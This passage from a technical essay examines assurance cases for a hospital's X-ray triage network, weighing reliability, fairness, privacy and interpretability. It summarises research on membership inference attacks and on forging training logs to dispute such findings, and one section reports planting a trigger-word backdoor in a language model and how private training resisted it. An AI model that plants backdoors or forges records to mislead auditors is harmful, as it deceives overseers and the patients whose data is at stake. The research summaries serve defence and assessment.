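Canaries avoid this problem. A regulator could prepare 1,000 artificial scans with different random marks, pick one at random, and have the vendor include it in the training set. After training, the regulator would rank all 1,000 by how confidently the network labels them. If the chosen scan had no effect on the network, it would be equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so it would land in the top 10 at most 1 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result that, for the top k of N candidates, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. They propose the test for people who suspect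 that a company trained on their data, but it would suit a regulator equally well. The test directly shows only whether the network retains traces of canaries, so the regulator would still have to argue that real patients are no easier to detect.

A model owner may be able to discredit a correct claim that a record was in the training data. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, show how the owner can forge a training log that omits the record by replacing each batch that contained it with another that changes the network in almost the same way. They produced valid logs for at least 98.8 percent of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for outliers, which are also the records that attacks detect best. Kong and colleagues say that their result has no bearing on audits that owners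 run before release, so a vendor could not use it to dismiss its own bad result.

### Data governance and the European regulators

Alongside the technical evidence, European regulators want a third kind, about how the vendor collected, stored and shared the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues opinions to keep the GDPR's application consistent, set out its position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), at the Irish authority's request.

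Under the opinion, a trained model is not automatically anonymous just because it contains only numbers. To count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining such data through queries, must be "insignificant" for any person in the training data. Authorities should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Because the test applies to any person, a vendor could not satisfy it with a low average likelihood. The EDPB does not translate "insignificant" into a value of ε or a true-positive rate, so the X-ray vendor has to propose a figure and defend it.

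The opinion treats the different kinds of evidence much as an assessor should. It lists differential privacy among the training methods that authorities should look for. Under the opinion, a test against known attacks counts only as evidence of resistance to those attacks. The opinion also calls for code reviews, a record of who tested the model and how, and an explanation of how the vendor chose and reduced its data. If an authority cannot confirm from this evidence that the vendor took effective measures, it may conclude that the vendor has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

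The EDPB says that authorities may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one open to the public. The hospital could restrict who may query the network and have it return only the queue, without a probability. That would block LiRA as Carlini and colleagues describe it, but they left open whether attacks that use only the label can succeed at low false-positive rates. The EDPB also notes that restricting outputs may be ineffective against someone who has the model itself.

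The familiar precaution of removing names from the training scans would not stop the insurer, who already has a copy of the scan with the patient's name on it.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to differential privacy, calls the choice between formal guarantees, informal protections and audits a business or policy decision, and warns that sometimes none of them is enough. More simply, the vendor could leave the tuberculosis clinic's scans out of the training set. The network might then be worse at recognising tuberculosis, but no attack on it could reveal whose scans the clinic had taken.

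## When strengthening one property weakens another

Leaving out the tuberculosis clinic's scans would improve privacy but reduce accuracy somewhat, and many other techniques that improve one property also affect another. A vendor who argues for reliability, interpretability, fairness and privacy separately could end up with sound arguments that each apply to a different network.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, survey these side effects and suggest that they have two underlying causes, overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting is the gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Researchers measure memorisation of a single training record by training many networks with the record and many without it, then comparing how often each group labels it correctly. If the networks trained with the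 record label it correctly 95 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, the memorisation score is 0.85. Either can occur without the other in networks trained on toy data.

This account is still a conjecture, although Duddu and colleagues used it to predict two new interactions and confirmed both in experiments. The table applies it to four techniques that the X-ray vendor might use.

| Technique | Link to memorisation | Possible side effect | New network? |
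|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Reduces it | More errors for small groups | Yes |
| Fairness constraint during training | Increases it for some records from badly served groups | Easier membership inference against those groups | Yes |
| Training on altered images | Makes training records easier to tell from new ones | Easier membership inference | Yes |
| Showing explanations | Leaves it unchanged but can reveal it | Easier membership inference | No |

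### Why private training costs small groups most

In the best-known demonstration, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network still recognised 97 percent of 8s and 99 percent of 2s. A network with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 6.23 recognised only 77 percent of 8s but 98 percent of 2s.

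Private training limits how much each image can change the network, then adds noise. In a batch of 256 images, about 28 show each common digit and only two or three show an 8. If each image can contribute at most 1, the images of a common digit can contribute up to 28 in total, and the 8s up to 2 or 3. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is small compared with 28 but can hide much of a contribution of 2.

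The gradient limit and the noise each did less harm alone than together, and with only one of them the network recognised 93 percent of 8s. Without the limit, the gradients from the 8s were large enough to outweigh the noise. Longer training did not close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but also weakened the privacy guarantee.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in tweets, wildlife photographs and a set of 30,000 faces, 500 of which had darker skin. Group size was not the only factor, because the private network did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare in the wildlife photographs. A hospital therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy for each group rather than infer it from the group's size.

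*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure of unfairness from earlier work by Esipova and colleagues. A group's drop in accuracy is the accuracy of the best non-private network on that group minus the average accuracy of private ones. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' drops. In the digit experiment, accuracy dropped by about 20 points for 8s and 1 point for 2s, a difference of 19. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) is an early attempt to design private training that avoids such a difference. But the measure only compares groups, so unfairness would also be zero if a method lowered every group's accuracy by 20 points.

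More recent results show that the average loss of accuracy from private training can be fairly small. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) adapted a three-billion-parameter language model to classify the sentiment of short texts. Private training lowered overall accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. The loss for a small group could be much larger than these overall figures.

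### Whether rare cases have to be memorised

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has argued that some memorisation is the price of accuracy. Applied to X-rays, his argument has four premises.

1. Scans come in many kinds, most of them rare, and the rare kinds together make up a noticeable share of all scans.
2. A training set therefore contains many scans that are the only example of their kind.
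3. The common kinds do not reveal the correct label for a rare kind.
4. From one example, a training procedure cannot tell a rare kind that will recur from a one-off oddity or a labelling mistake.

To label future scans of a rare kind correctly, the network has to memorise the label of its one training example of that kind. It will also memorise some oddities and mistakes, because it cannot distinguish them from the examples that will be useful.

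Suppose 200 urgent conditions each appear once in the training set, and each will appear in about 1 in 200,000 future scans. Together they account for 1 scan in 1,000. A network that learned nothing from these single examples and sent all these scans to the routine queue would use up the hospital's entire allowance for dangerous failures.

Differential privacy limits how much a network can learn from a single example. Suppose networks trained without any examples of a rare disease identify it correctly 10 percent of the time. By the definition of differential privacy, adding one example at ε = 1 can raise this to at most e × 10 percent, or about 27 percent, if δ is negligible. With two examples the limit is 74 percent, and with three it is about 96 percent. A private network can learn to recognize a rare disease, but it needs examples from more than one patient.

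The third premise is the easiest to doubt for X-rays. A rim of air around the lung looks much the same even in patients who are unusual in other ways, so a network might label a rare kind of scan correctly from what it learned on common ones. The second premise also weakens as the training set grows, since a kind of scan that appears once in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million.

The argument also concerns memorised labels. A network can memorise that one scan was urgent without storing anything an attacker could use to rebuild the image. But memorising the label makes membership inference easier, because it creates the difference attackers look for between networks trained with and without the scan.

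### Two ways to equalise errors

If a network makes more mistakes about one group, the vendor can retrain it with a constraint that makes the groups' error rates more similar. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) tested how this affects privacy, using equalized odds as the constraint and running a separate membership inference attack on each subgroup with the same protected attribute and true label.

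One experiment trained decision trees on 16,672 law school records, with race as the protected attribute. The worst-served subgroup made up 2.7 percent of the data. Adding a fairness constraint reduced this subgroup's privacy. An attack that infers whether a person's record was in the training data became more accurate against the subgroup, rising from 71.1 to 81.8 percent, where guessing would score 50. The trees' accuracy on the subgroup's training records rose from 43.4 to 54.3 percent, but their accuracy on new records from the subgroup rose only from 10.8 to 11.8 percent.

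The error gap on new records still shrank by 6.3 points, but about five-sixths of that reduction came from a fall in accuracy, from 28.6 to 23.3 percent, for people with the same true label in the other racial group. Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap narrows because the better-off group does worse.

Chang and Shokri produced a more extreme case with synthetic data, on which they compared the constraint with a method that adjusts a network's outputs after training.

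| Method | Correct on new data, worst-served subgroup | Correct on new data, better-served subgroup | Attack accuracy, worst-served subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 39.1% | 84.7% | 63.9% |
| Constraint during training | 49.2% | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| Outputs adjusted afterwards | 41.0% | 47.9% | 55.0% |

Adjusting the outputs nearly equalised the error rates and made the attack less accurate. An assessor who looked only at the fairness gap and the privacy audit would prefer the adjusted network, although it is wrong about more than half of the people in both subgroups. The adjustment would not help the network meet a limit on every group's probability of failure on demand (pfd).

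The constraint weakened privacy less in simpler models. With shallower trees, it raised the attack's accuracy against the worst-served law school subgroup only from 56.1 to 58.3 percent. None of these experiments used medical images, and all measured average attack accuracy, which gives little indication of how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, nevertheless call the conflict between group fairness and privacy fundamental. They rely partly on a theorem by Cummings and colleagues that exact equality of opportunity is incompatible with differential privacy when δ is zero. The hospital needs neither exact equality nor a δ of zero, so the theorem does not prevent it from meeting a limit for every group while also providing a useful privacy guarantee.

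### Explanations that give away training scans

Heatmaps can reveal whether a scan was in the training set, even though adding them doesn't change the network. Training tends to move the boundary between labels away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples affect the output less, and their gradient heatmaps have smaller values. An attacker who sees unusually small values in a scan's heatmap can guess that the network was trained on that scan.

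Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that this works on shopping histories and Texas hospital records. It failed on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because the values in the maps varied too much between pictures. It also did no better than guessing against LIME. Shokri and colleagues did not count this in LIME's favour, because they suspected that the altered inputs LIME relies on were so unlike real data that the explanations missed what the network had memorised.

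The reassuring result for images did not hold up against a later attack. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, compared each image's map with maps from shadow networks trained with and without that image, as the likelihood-ratio attack does with probabilities. They attacked vision transformers adapted to CIFAR-10 and other image datasets. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the new attack found 9.3 percent of members, compared with 0.12 percent for the older attack and 5.4 percent for an attack using the network's error on each image.

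If a hospital hides the network's probabilities to protect privacy, releasing the raw values of a heatmap could undo that precaution, because the new attack works without the probabilities or the correct label. Rescaling every heatmap to the same total brightness would hide the quantity that the strongest attack used, but another attack might use the heatmap's shape.

Private training also helps. When Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju adapted the networks with differential privacy, the attack did little better than guessing and the networks stayed accurate. They did not test whether the maps were still useful, so a vendor who retrains this way would have to check that.

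Explanations that show similar training cases are much riskier. Jia and colleagues used influence functions to find which patients' records had caused their ventilator network's errors. This is safe when the engineers already have the records, but a system that showed such cases to users would disclose patients' data. Shokri and colleagues found that for some datasets an attacker could recover almost every training record by requesting enough explanations. Records from minorities were at particular risk because unusual records influence more decisions.

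### Robust training and its effect on the prior

The reliability argument gets part of its prior confidence from robustness. Adversarial training on altered images improves robustness. In the *SAFARI* experiments, it also made explanations more stable, so it seems to strengthen two claims.

Training a network to resist adversarial examples can weaken the privacy claim. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six robust training methods on three image datasets, measuring how much better than guessing an attacker could tell whether an image was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, this advantage rose from 14.9 percent with ordinary training to as much as 51.3 percent with robust training. The largest relative increase, to 4.5 times the original advantage, was on a dataset of faces and came from a method designed to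 make robustness provable, which a safety case would want.

Methods that make a network robust to altered images can enforce that robustness only around the training images, which gives those images more influence on the network. On CIFAR-10, 96 percent of the training images kept their correct label under attack, compared with 47 percent of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter a scan and check whether the network still labels it correctly, to help infer whether the scan was in the training set.

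The same gap can make the reliability argument too optimistic. An assessor who measured robustness around the training scans would see something like the 96 percent, while the hospital's patients would get something like the 47 percent. The prior should therefore come from scans that the vendor kept out of training.

Later work has not settled how broadly robust training weakens privacy. Strobel and Shokri say that a robust, accurate and private training method may still be possible. Waheed and colleagues found that robust training had no consistent effect on attribute inference. In census data, the attacker's accuracy at guessing both race and sex rose by about 2 points. In photographs of faces, it fell slightly for sex and varied too much for race to show a trend.

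They also report that a well-trained network for a set of about 202,000 faces resisted membership inference, but one they deliberately overfitted did not. This suggests that plentiful data can prevent much of the leakage. A vendor still needs to run the attack, because Carlini and colleagues found large differences in leakage between networks that overfitted equally.

### Changes that help more than one property

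Private training can protect a network from sabotage. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in their language model by adding a trigger word to some training texts and giving those texts the label they wanted. With 67 altered texts out of 67,349, the trigger worked 98.9 percent of the time after ordinary training but only 2.0 percent of the time after private training at ε = 1. With 673 altered texts, it worked about half the time after private training, and with 3,367 altered texts, private training gave no real protection.

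Private training protects against sabotage for the same reason that it harms small groups. It limits what the network can learn from a few records, whether they are 67 sabotaged records or the records of 67 patients with a rare disease. The formal guarantee for a group of 67 records is far too weak to establish this protection, so a vendor should present the protection as an experimental result.

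A fairness constraint can also help one kind of privacy while harming another. According to Duddu and colleagues, it makes the network's outputs more similar across groups, which makes it harder for attackers to infer a person's group from those outputs.

The most promising change is to collect more training scans from underrepresented groups. The network is then less likely to memorise individual patients, and private training is less likely to obscure what those patients have in common. In Chang and Shokri's synthetic experiments, membership risk for the worst-served subgroup fell as the training set grew, and it was higher when that subgroup supplied fewer records. But collecting more scans means that more patients have to entrust theirs to the vendor.

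### What retraining does to the evidence

Suppose a privacy audit shows that an attacker can infer whether a patient's scan was used to train the X-ray network, and the vendor retrains it with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1 for each patient. The hospital's record of 3,000 scans without a dangerous failure applies only to the old network. Each of the four claims needs an argument that covers the new one.

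**Reliability.** The hospital can reuse part of the old record by comparing the two networks. If the new network misses an urgent scan, then either the old one missed it too or the scan has moved from the urgent queue to the routine one. So

new pfd ≤ old pfd + share of scans that are urgent and have moved to the routine queue

Suppose the hospital has 100,000 older scans that nobody has graded for urgency and that neither network trained on. It runs both networks on them, and 300 scans move from urgent to routine. Radiologists have to grade only those 300, and they find that 30 are urgent, which is 0.0003 of all the scans. The true share is below about 0.00045 with 99 percent confidence.

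To keep the new network's pfd within 0.001, the old network's pfd must then be at most 0.00055. Conservative Bayesian inference, applied to the old record with the same prior, gives a confidence of 0.972 in that tighter limit. Subtracting the 1 percent doubt about the count leaves a confidence of about 0.96 that the new network's pfd is within 0.001. This is lower than the old network's 0.993, but the hospital has it before the new network handles any patients.

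**Fairness.** Twelve of the 30 newly missed scans come from the minority that makes up 5 percent of patients. That is 12 failures in 5,000 scans, or 0.0024, more than twice the limit for each group. If the true rate were 0.001, we would see this many failures in about one in 200 such samples. The rate for everyone else rose by only about 0.0002, so the overall reliability claim still holds even though the fairness claim fails.

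**Interpretability.** The new network produces new maps, so the old agreement rate of 57.5 percent no longer applies. The radiologists' 1,000 outlines still apply because they describe the scans, and the hospital can compare the new maps with them with almost no extra work. It has to repeat the faithfulness tests. If the maps look noticeably different, it should also repeat any trial of whether they help staff catch mistakes.

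The privacy guarantee covers the new network but does not protect patients from attacks on copies of the old one, which had no guarantee. For patients whose scans trained both networks, the safety case can therefore claim no more privacy than the old network provides.

The vendor now has to repair fairness without losing the privacy guarantee. It could repeat the minority's scans during training or give them more weight, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that this invalidates the usual privacy calculation, which assumes a fixed limit on each scan's influence. Releasing a third network trained on the same patients at ε = 1 could also raise the combined ε of the two releases to 2, which would nearly triple the share of those patients an attacker could find at a low false-positive rate.

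Collecting more minority scans before retraining is slower but more likely to work. If the hospital has to use the private network in the meantime, radiologists could read all minority patients' scans, about ten a day, within the hour. This would not change the network, so the evidence for the other three claims would still apply. But the hospital would have to record patients' ethnicity, use it to decide whose scans are read first, and justify this to its lawyers and patients.

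## Ways to combine the claims in one assurance case

The evidence for the retrained X-ray network's reliability and privacy looks strong, but its probability of failure on demand (pfd) for minority patients exceeds that group's limit, and its heatmaps need new tests. Someone still has to decide whether to deploy it. How the assurance case combines the claims affects which weaknesses can block deployment and who has grounds to object.

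### Parallel goals under one safety claim

Zhao and colleagues put reliability at the same level as the other properties, all directly under the claim that the network is sufficiently safe. If a new concern comes up, the hospital adds another goal at that level without changing the others.

The main advantage of this structure is that a failed fairness claim blocks the top claim, however good the reliability record is. A reviewer can also quickly see which goals have no evidence under them.

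But the diagram shows each property as a separate goal, even though they affect each other. Private training improved privacy but pushed minority patients over their limit, and the diagram has no place to explain why the hospital should accept one change for the sake of the other.

It also has no place for benefits. A network that ignored the X-ray and sent every scan to the urgent queue would be useless, yet it would meet all four goals. Its pfd would be zero for every group, it would reveal nothing about any training patient, and anyone could understand its decisions.

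### Other properties as support for safety

A stricter approach would include fairness, privacy and interpretability only where they help to show that nobody gets hurt. Jia and colleagues used explanations this way in their ventilator case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does something similar in the part of its argument about the trained model, where it counts balanced training data and explainable outputs as evidence that the model meets its safety requirements.

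This approach is attractive because all the evidence traces back to a harm. Habli and colleagues describe a system that learned to recommend drug doses for sepsis. One of the drugs raises blood pressure, and a sudden change in its dose can be dangerous. Across 2,160 patient cases, the system recommended a large jump in dose 35 percent of the time, while clinicians had made one 3 percent of the time. The developers gave the system information about the change in dose and penalised large jumps during training, which reduced the figure to 8 percent. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but a reader can see how the hazard led to the change in training and how the measurement tests that change.

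Privacy has almost no place in this structure, because an insurer who discovers that someone attended a tuberculosis clinic has not injured anyone. Data protection law requires privacy directly, whereas a safety case would have to rely on the long and speculative argument that patients who fear disclosure will avoid X-rays and become ill. Fairness fits better, but a large gap between two groups would not matter if both were within the limit.

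### An ethics argument on top

Habli and colleagues' full argument, called BIG, covers much more than individual AI models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Balanced means that safety is weighed with other values, integrated means that the social and technical arguments connect, and grounded means that both build on established safety engineering. An ethics argument sits at the top, with one or more system safety arguments below it and arguments about individual AI models at the bottom.

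The ethics layer comes from Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. It uses four principles from medical ethics:

- Beneficence means that the people affected should benefit.
- Non-maleficence means that the system should not cause unjustified harm, which includes invasions of privacy and discriminatory bias as well as injury.
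- Respect for autonomy means that people keep appropriate control over their own lives and over the system.
- Justice concerns how the benefits, risks and constraints fall on different people.

Transparency supports the other four. It covers both explanations of the system's outputs and records of the decisions people made while building it, such as why they chose a particular dataset.

The top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues define this to mean that no affected person could reasonably reject the decision to use it. An objection counts only if it is reasonable given other people's interests as well as the objector's own.

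The justice claim, directly under this, is that the benefits, the tolerable risks that remain and the tolerable constraints on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. An equitable distribution should take account of existing injustices, so it need not be equal.

Two lines of argument support the justice claim. The first considers benefit, harm and autonomy separately. The second considers them together, using tables of each group's benefits and burdens. A combined table for the X-ray network might look like this.

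| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | Urgent scans read sooner | An urgent scan left in the routine queue | Little say in how the hospital sorts their scans |
| Minority patients | The same | More missed scans, unless a radiologist reads them within the hour | The hospital must record their ethnicity |
| People whose scans trained the network | None, unless they also use a hospital that has it | Someone discovers that their scan was in the training set | Perhaps nobody asked them |
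| Radiologists | Less time spent sorting | Blame for the network's mistakes | The network sets the order of their work |

Porter and colleagues then set three tasks. The first is to remove unacceptable combinations of roles. No group should bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit should get compensation. The third row of the table fails this test, because a former patient of the tuberculosis clinic may live hundreds of miles from the hospital and get nothing from the network. Under the parallel goals, a guarantee of ε = 1 would have passed without anyone asking what that patient got in return. If the developers cannot remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that using the system would be unacceptable.

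The second task is to check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The last task is a discussion among experts and the people affected, or representatives they trust. The participants go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. This method, called reflective equilibrium, is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that real participants could do this, so they suggest having an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion impartial.

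The system safety argument underneath is more familiar. Its claim is that the whole system stays safe throughout its life, both inside and outside its intended operating conditions. The hospital would have to argue that the system stays safe when someone feeds the network a blurred film or a child's scan, as well as with ordinary patients. Engineers identify the hazards, derive requirements that control them, and pass some of those requirements down to the model. The model argument then covers six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A vendor who had adapted a general-purpose image model would also need an argument about that.

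Porter and colleagues say the pattern's main practical limitation is that nobody has settled how to measure harms such as lost privacy, or how much of them is tolerable. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge a shortage of practical methods for turning principles into requirements. One candidate method comes from work on a robot that helps people dress. A mixed team turns social, legal and ethical norms into precise rules, and software checks for rules that conflict or repeat each other. This could reveal a conflict between a privacy rule and a safety rule, but people would still have to decide which takes priority.

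### Who chooses the claims

Porter and colleagues supply the structure and invite the people affected to help fill it in and revise it. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, want participation to shape more of the argument. They object that audits and documentation tools usually arrive after developers have made the important choices, so they want deliberation to run through the whole project. Their starting point is the six-step method that safety engineers already use:

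1. State the goal.
2. Define the terms it relies on.
3. Choose a strategy for arguing it.
4. State the basis for that strategy.
5. Work the strategy out in detail.
6. Find the evidence.

If patients took part from step 1, they might define fairness in a way no engineer would have considered. For example, they might ask that patients who are bad at chasing the hospital by telephone wait no longer than others. However, two hospitals with the same network could then produce assurance cases that nobody can compare, and each case would depend a good deal on who came to the meetings.

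*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) starts from the users' ethical requirements, collects evidence for them, and has ethics experts or regulators validate that evidence. Zhou and Chen try this on software that shortlists job applicants. They use the hazard analysis in Leveson and Thomas's handbook to find out what could go wrong, and they count loss of fairness as a loss, alongside loss of money or reputation.

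For the X-ray network, the loss might be that minority patients wait longer for urgent care. The hazard is that the network misses more of their urgent scans, and the unsafe action is sending those scans to the routine queue. One possible constraint is that radiologists read the scans within the hour, which is much more specific than a general commitment to fairness. But the network's users are the hospital and its staff, so an analyst who asked only users what they wanted could easily overlook the tuberculosis clinic's patients.

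### Separate cases and a trade-off argument

The hospital could also make separate arguments: a safety case for the medical device regulator, a privacy case for the data protection authority, a fairness case, and a short argument that the combination is acceptable. Separate cases are common. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists safety, security, reliability and ethics cases among the established types. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases and security cases as historically separate domains, despite efforts to integrate them.

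This arrangement suits the way institutions work. A radiologist should not have to check a differential privacy proof, and privacy audit details that would help an attacker can stay out of a widely read document. If someone invents a better membership inference attack, the privacy team can update its case without reopening the others. Goal Structuring Notation already allows an argument to cite a claim that another module supports. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) has chapters on modular assurance and on balancing risk against benefit.

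The trade-off argument is the document most likely to go unwritten, because each regulator asks for its own case and none asks for an argument connecting them. The cases can also become inconsistent over time, with the privacy case describing the retrained network while the safety case still relies on the old network's record.

These structures can be combined. For the X-ray network, the most promising approach is probably to write separate cases for the four properties and link them with Porter and colleagues' justice argument. This keeps the specialists' work separate but makes someone responsible for the trade-offs and provides a method for settling them.

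### How sure the hospital can be of everything at once

Suppose the hospital holds each of its four claims with 95 percent confidence. Each claim then carries a 5 percent doubt, and the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts:

P(all four true) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.80

If a hospital has 95 percent confidence in each of four claims and the claims are independent, its confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. If the claims can only be false together, it is 95 percent. A hospital that knows nothing about how the claims depend on each other can rely on only 80 percent. To guarantee 95 percent overall, it would need 98.75 percent confidence in each claim.

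*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and assessing assurance cases, recommends multiplying the confidences when the claims are independent and the reasoning is deductive, and adding the doubts otherwise. It warns that adding is often very conservative.

The worst case can happen, though. For example, the only doubt about fairness and privacy may be whether the vendor added as much noise during training as it recorded. If it added more, the network may be too inaccurate for minority patients, and if it added less, the privacy guarantee is false. The two claims cannot both fail, so the total doubt is the sum of the doubts about each.

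More often, the claims share some of their doubt. If 3 of the 5 percentage points for every claim come from one worry, such as whether the vendor delivered the network it tested, the hospital should count that worry once. The total doubt is then at most 3 + (4 × 2) = 11 percent, and the guaranteed confidence rises to 89 percent. It therefore helps to argue for shared assumptions separately.

When doubts are added, dividing a case into more claims lowers the confidence it can guarantee. If each claim has 95 percent confidence, a careful team that lists 20 claims can guarantee 0 percent, while a careless team that lists only four can guarantee 80 percent. The method would therefore be a poor way to compare two vendors. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests it for small arguments in which confidence is already high.

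The meaning of some of the numbers is also unclear. The hospital's confidence of about 96 percent in the retrained network's reliability comes from a calculation with stated assumptions, but a figure of 95 percent for "the network relies on signs of disease" would be somebody's judgement. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when practitioners used it, because proponents usually offer one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also finds that the numbers are hard to produce, but that trying to produce them can improve the case. The hospital should probably work out the joint figure and use it to find the weakest claims, but not present it as the main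 result.

### Where the limits come from

Engineers can derive a pfd target from the risk of the whole system. The hospital handles about 73,000 scans a year. Suppose it will accept at most 66 patients a year whose urgent scans sit unnoticed in the routine queue, and that same-day checks catch one misrouted scan in ten. Then

pfd × 0.9 × 73,000 ≤ 66

and the pfd can be at most about 1 in 1,000. If the hospital doubled the checks, the network's own target could be slightly looser. This is engineering, but the 66 is not. Someone had to decide how many delayed patients a year the hospital could defend.

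A comparison with current practice can sometimes replace that decision. Habli and colleagues describe requirements for a satellite system that detects wildfires. The system must find 95 percent of the active fires that its instrument captures in the target area, and locate each fire to within 200 metres. For false alarms, it only has to do no worse than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

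The standard "no worse than today" works badly for privacy. Before the vendor trained the network, nobody faced any risk from being in its training set, so the standard would require zero risk. The vendor could achieve that for a person only by leaving their scans out. The European Data Protection Board's term, "insignificant", allows some risk but doesn't specify how much. Porter and colleagues leave open what the thresholds for privacy and bias should be, and whether there should be any.

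The hospital can derive the fairness limit of 1 in 1,000 for each group in the same way as the overall limit, because both are based on the same injury. But which groups to count, and how large a gap between groups to allow below the limit, are policy questions.

How to set the interpretability requirement depends on what the explanations are for. If heatmaps are meant to help reviewers catch mistakes, the system's risk target determines what share of mistakes the reviewers have to catch. A fault tree can't show how good an explanation has to be if it is given simply because patients deserve one.

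*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk-based, comparative and normative arguments, among others, and allows one case to mix them. The hospital could label each limit with the type of argument that supports it. A reviewer would then know whether to check the arithmetic, the baseline or the value judgement.

### Whether high reliability can make up for weak privacy

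Suppose the vendor loosened the privacy guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 2, and the lower noise in training reduced the pfd from 0.0010 to 0.0008. The network would then miss about 15 fewer urgent scans a year. But if it was trained on scans from 50,000 people, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent could identify up to about 235 more of those people.

An assessor who added up weighted scores for every property would allow this trade, or any other, given the right weights. With parallel goals, the answer depends on whether ε = 2 is within the privacy limit. If it exceeds the limit, the trade is ruled out however many patients it would save. If it is within the limit, the structure doesn't help the vendor choose between the two versions.

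There are good reasons not to let high reliability make up for a failed privacy claim. Reliability benefits the hospital's patients, while the privacy failure mostly harms other people whose data is in the training set, and that harm is permanent. A vendor allowed to offset a failed claim with a successful one will also tend to do so for the failure that is most expensive to fix.

An absolute rule could do harm in a town with no radiologist, where a network with a mediocre privacy guarantee might save many lives. Refusing the network to protect the training patients from a small risk would be hard to defend. The honest response is to argue openly for a looser privacy limit and tell the people affected, because keeping the limit while letting reliability outweigh it would hide the decision from them.

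Porter and colleagues' pattern comes close to this position. The arguments about harm and autonomy must succeed separately, and only the remaining risks and constraints that are judged tolerable enter the discussion of trade-offs. For the vendor's proposal, a limit of ε = 2 would allow both versions to be discussed, with someone representing the patients whose data were used for training. A limit of ε = 1 would rule out the version with looser privacy protection unless the participants first agreed to change the limit.

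### The X-ray case in outline

The top claim has to be narrow enough to check. Here, it is that this version of the network may be used to sort adult chest X-rays at this hospital for six months, under listed restrictions, because nobody affected could reasonably reject that decision. The table sets out the supporting argument.

| Claim | Evidence | Monitoring | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of benefit, risk and constraint is equitable | The table of affected groups; a record of the discussion and the changes it led to | Review after six months or any retraining | Medical director |
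| The labels reflect clinical need | Radiologists relabel a sample without knowing who the patients are | Comparison with what later happened to patients | A senior radiologist |
| The pfd is at most 0.001 | The old network's record; the comparison of both networks on 100,000 archived scans | Same-day reading of 1 routine scan in 10 | Head of radiology |
| No listed group exceeds the same limit | The comparison, split by group; one-hour reading for the minority that failed; nothing yet for age groups | Misses and reading times for each group | Patient safety lead |
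| The network relies on signs of disease | Tests that remove tubes and hospital markers; maps compared with 1,000 outlines | Repeat tests when equipment or patients change | Vendor's chief engineer |
| Training adds little to any patient's exposure | A proof of ε = 1 per patient; code review; an audit with artificial records | New attacks as researchers publish them | Vendor's data protection officer |

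The interpretability claim is only that engineers checked the model for shortcuts before release, because a heatmap from a routine scan comes too late to protect the patient.

Several claims depend on each other, and the case should record these links so that a change to one claim alerts the owners of the others:

- Every claim about the network names the same file, so retraining reopens all of them.
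- If the labels are wrong, the reliability and fairness evidence both fail.
- Retraining on the same patients to repair the minority's results could raise their combined ε to 2.
- The one-hour reading rule requires records of ethnicity. The training guarantee does not protect those records, so they need a separate privacy argument.
- Maps from the old network, which had no privacy guarantee, must stay with the vendor.

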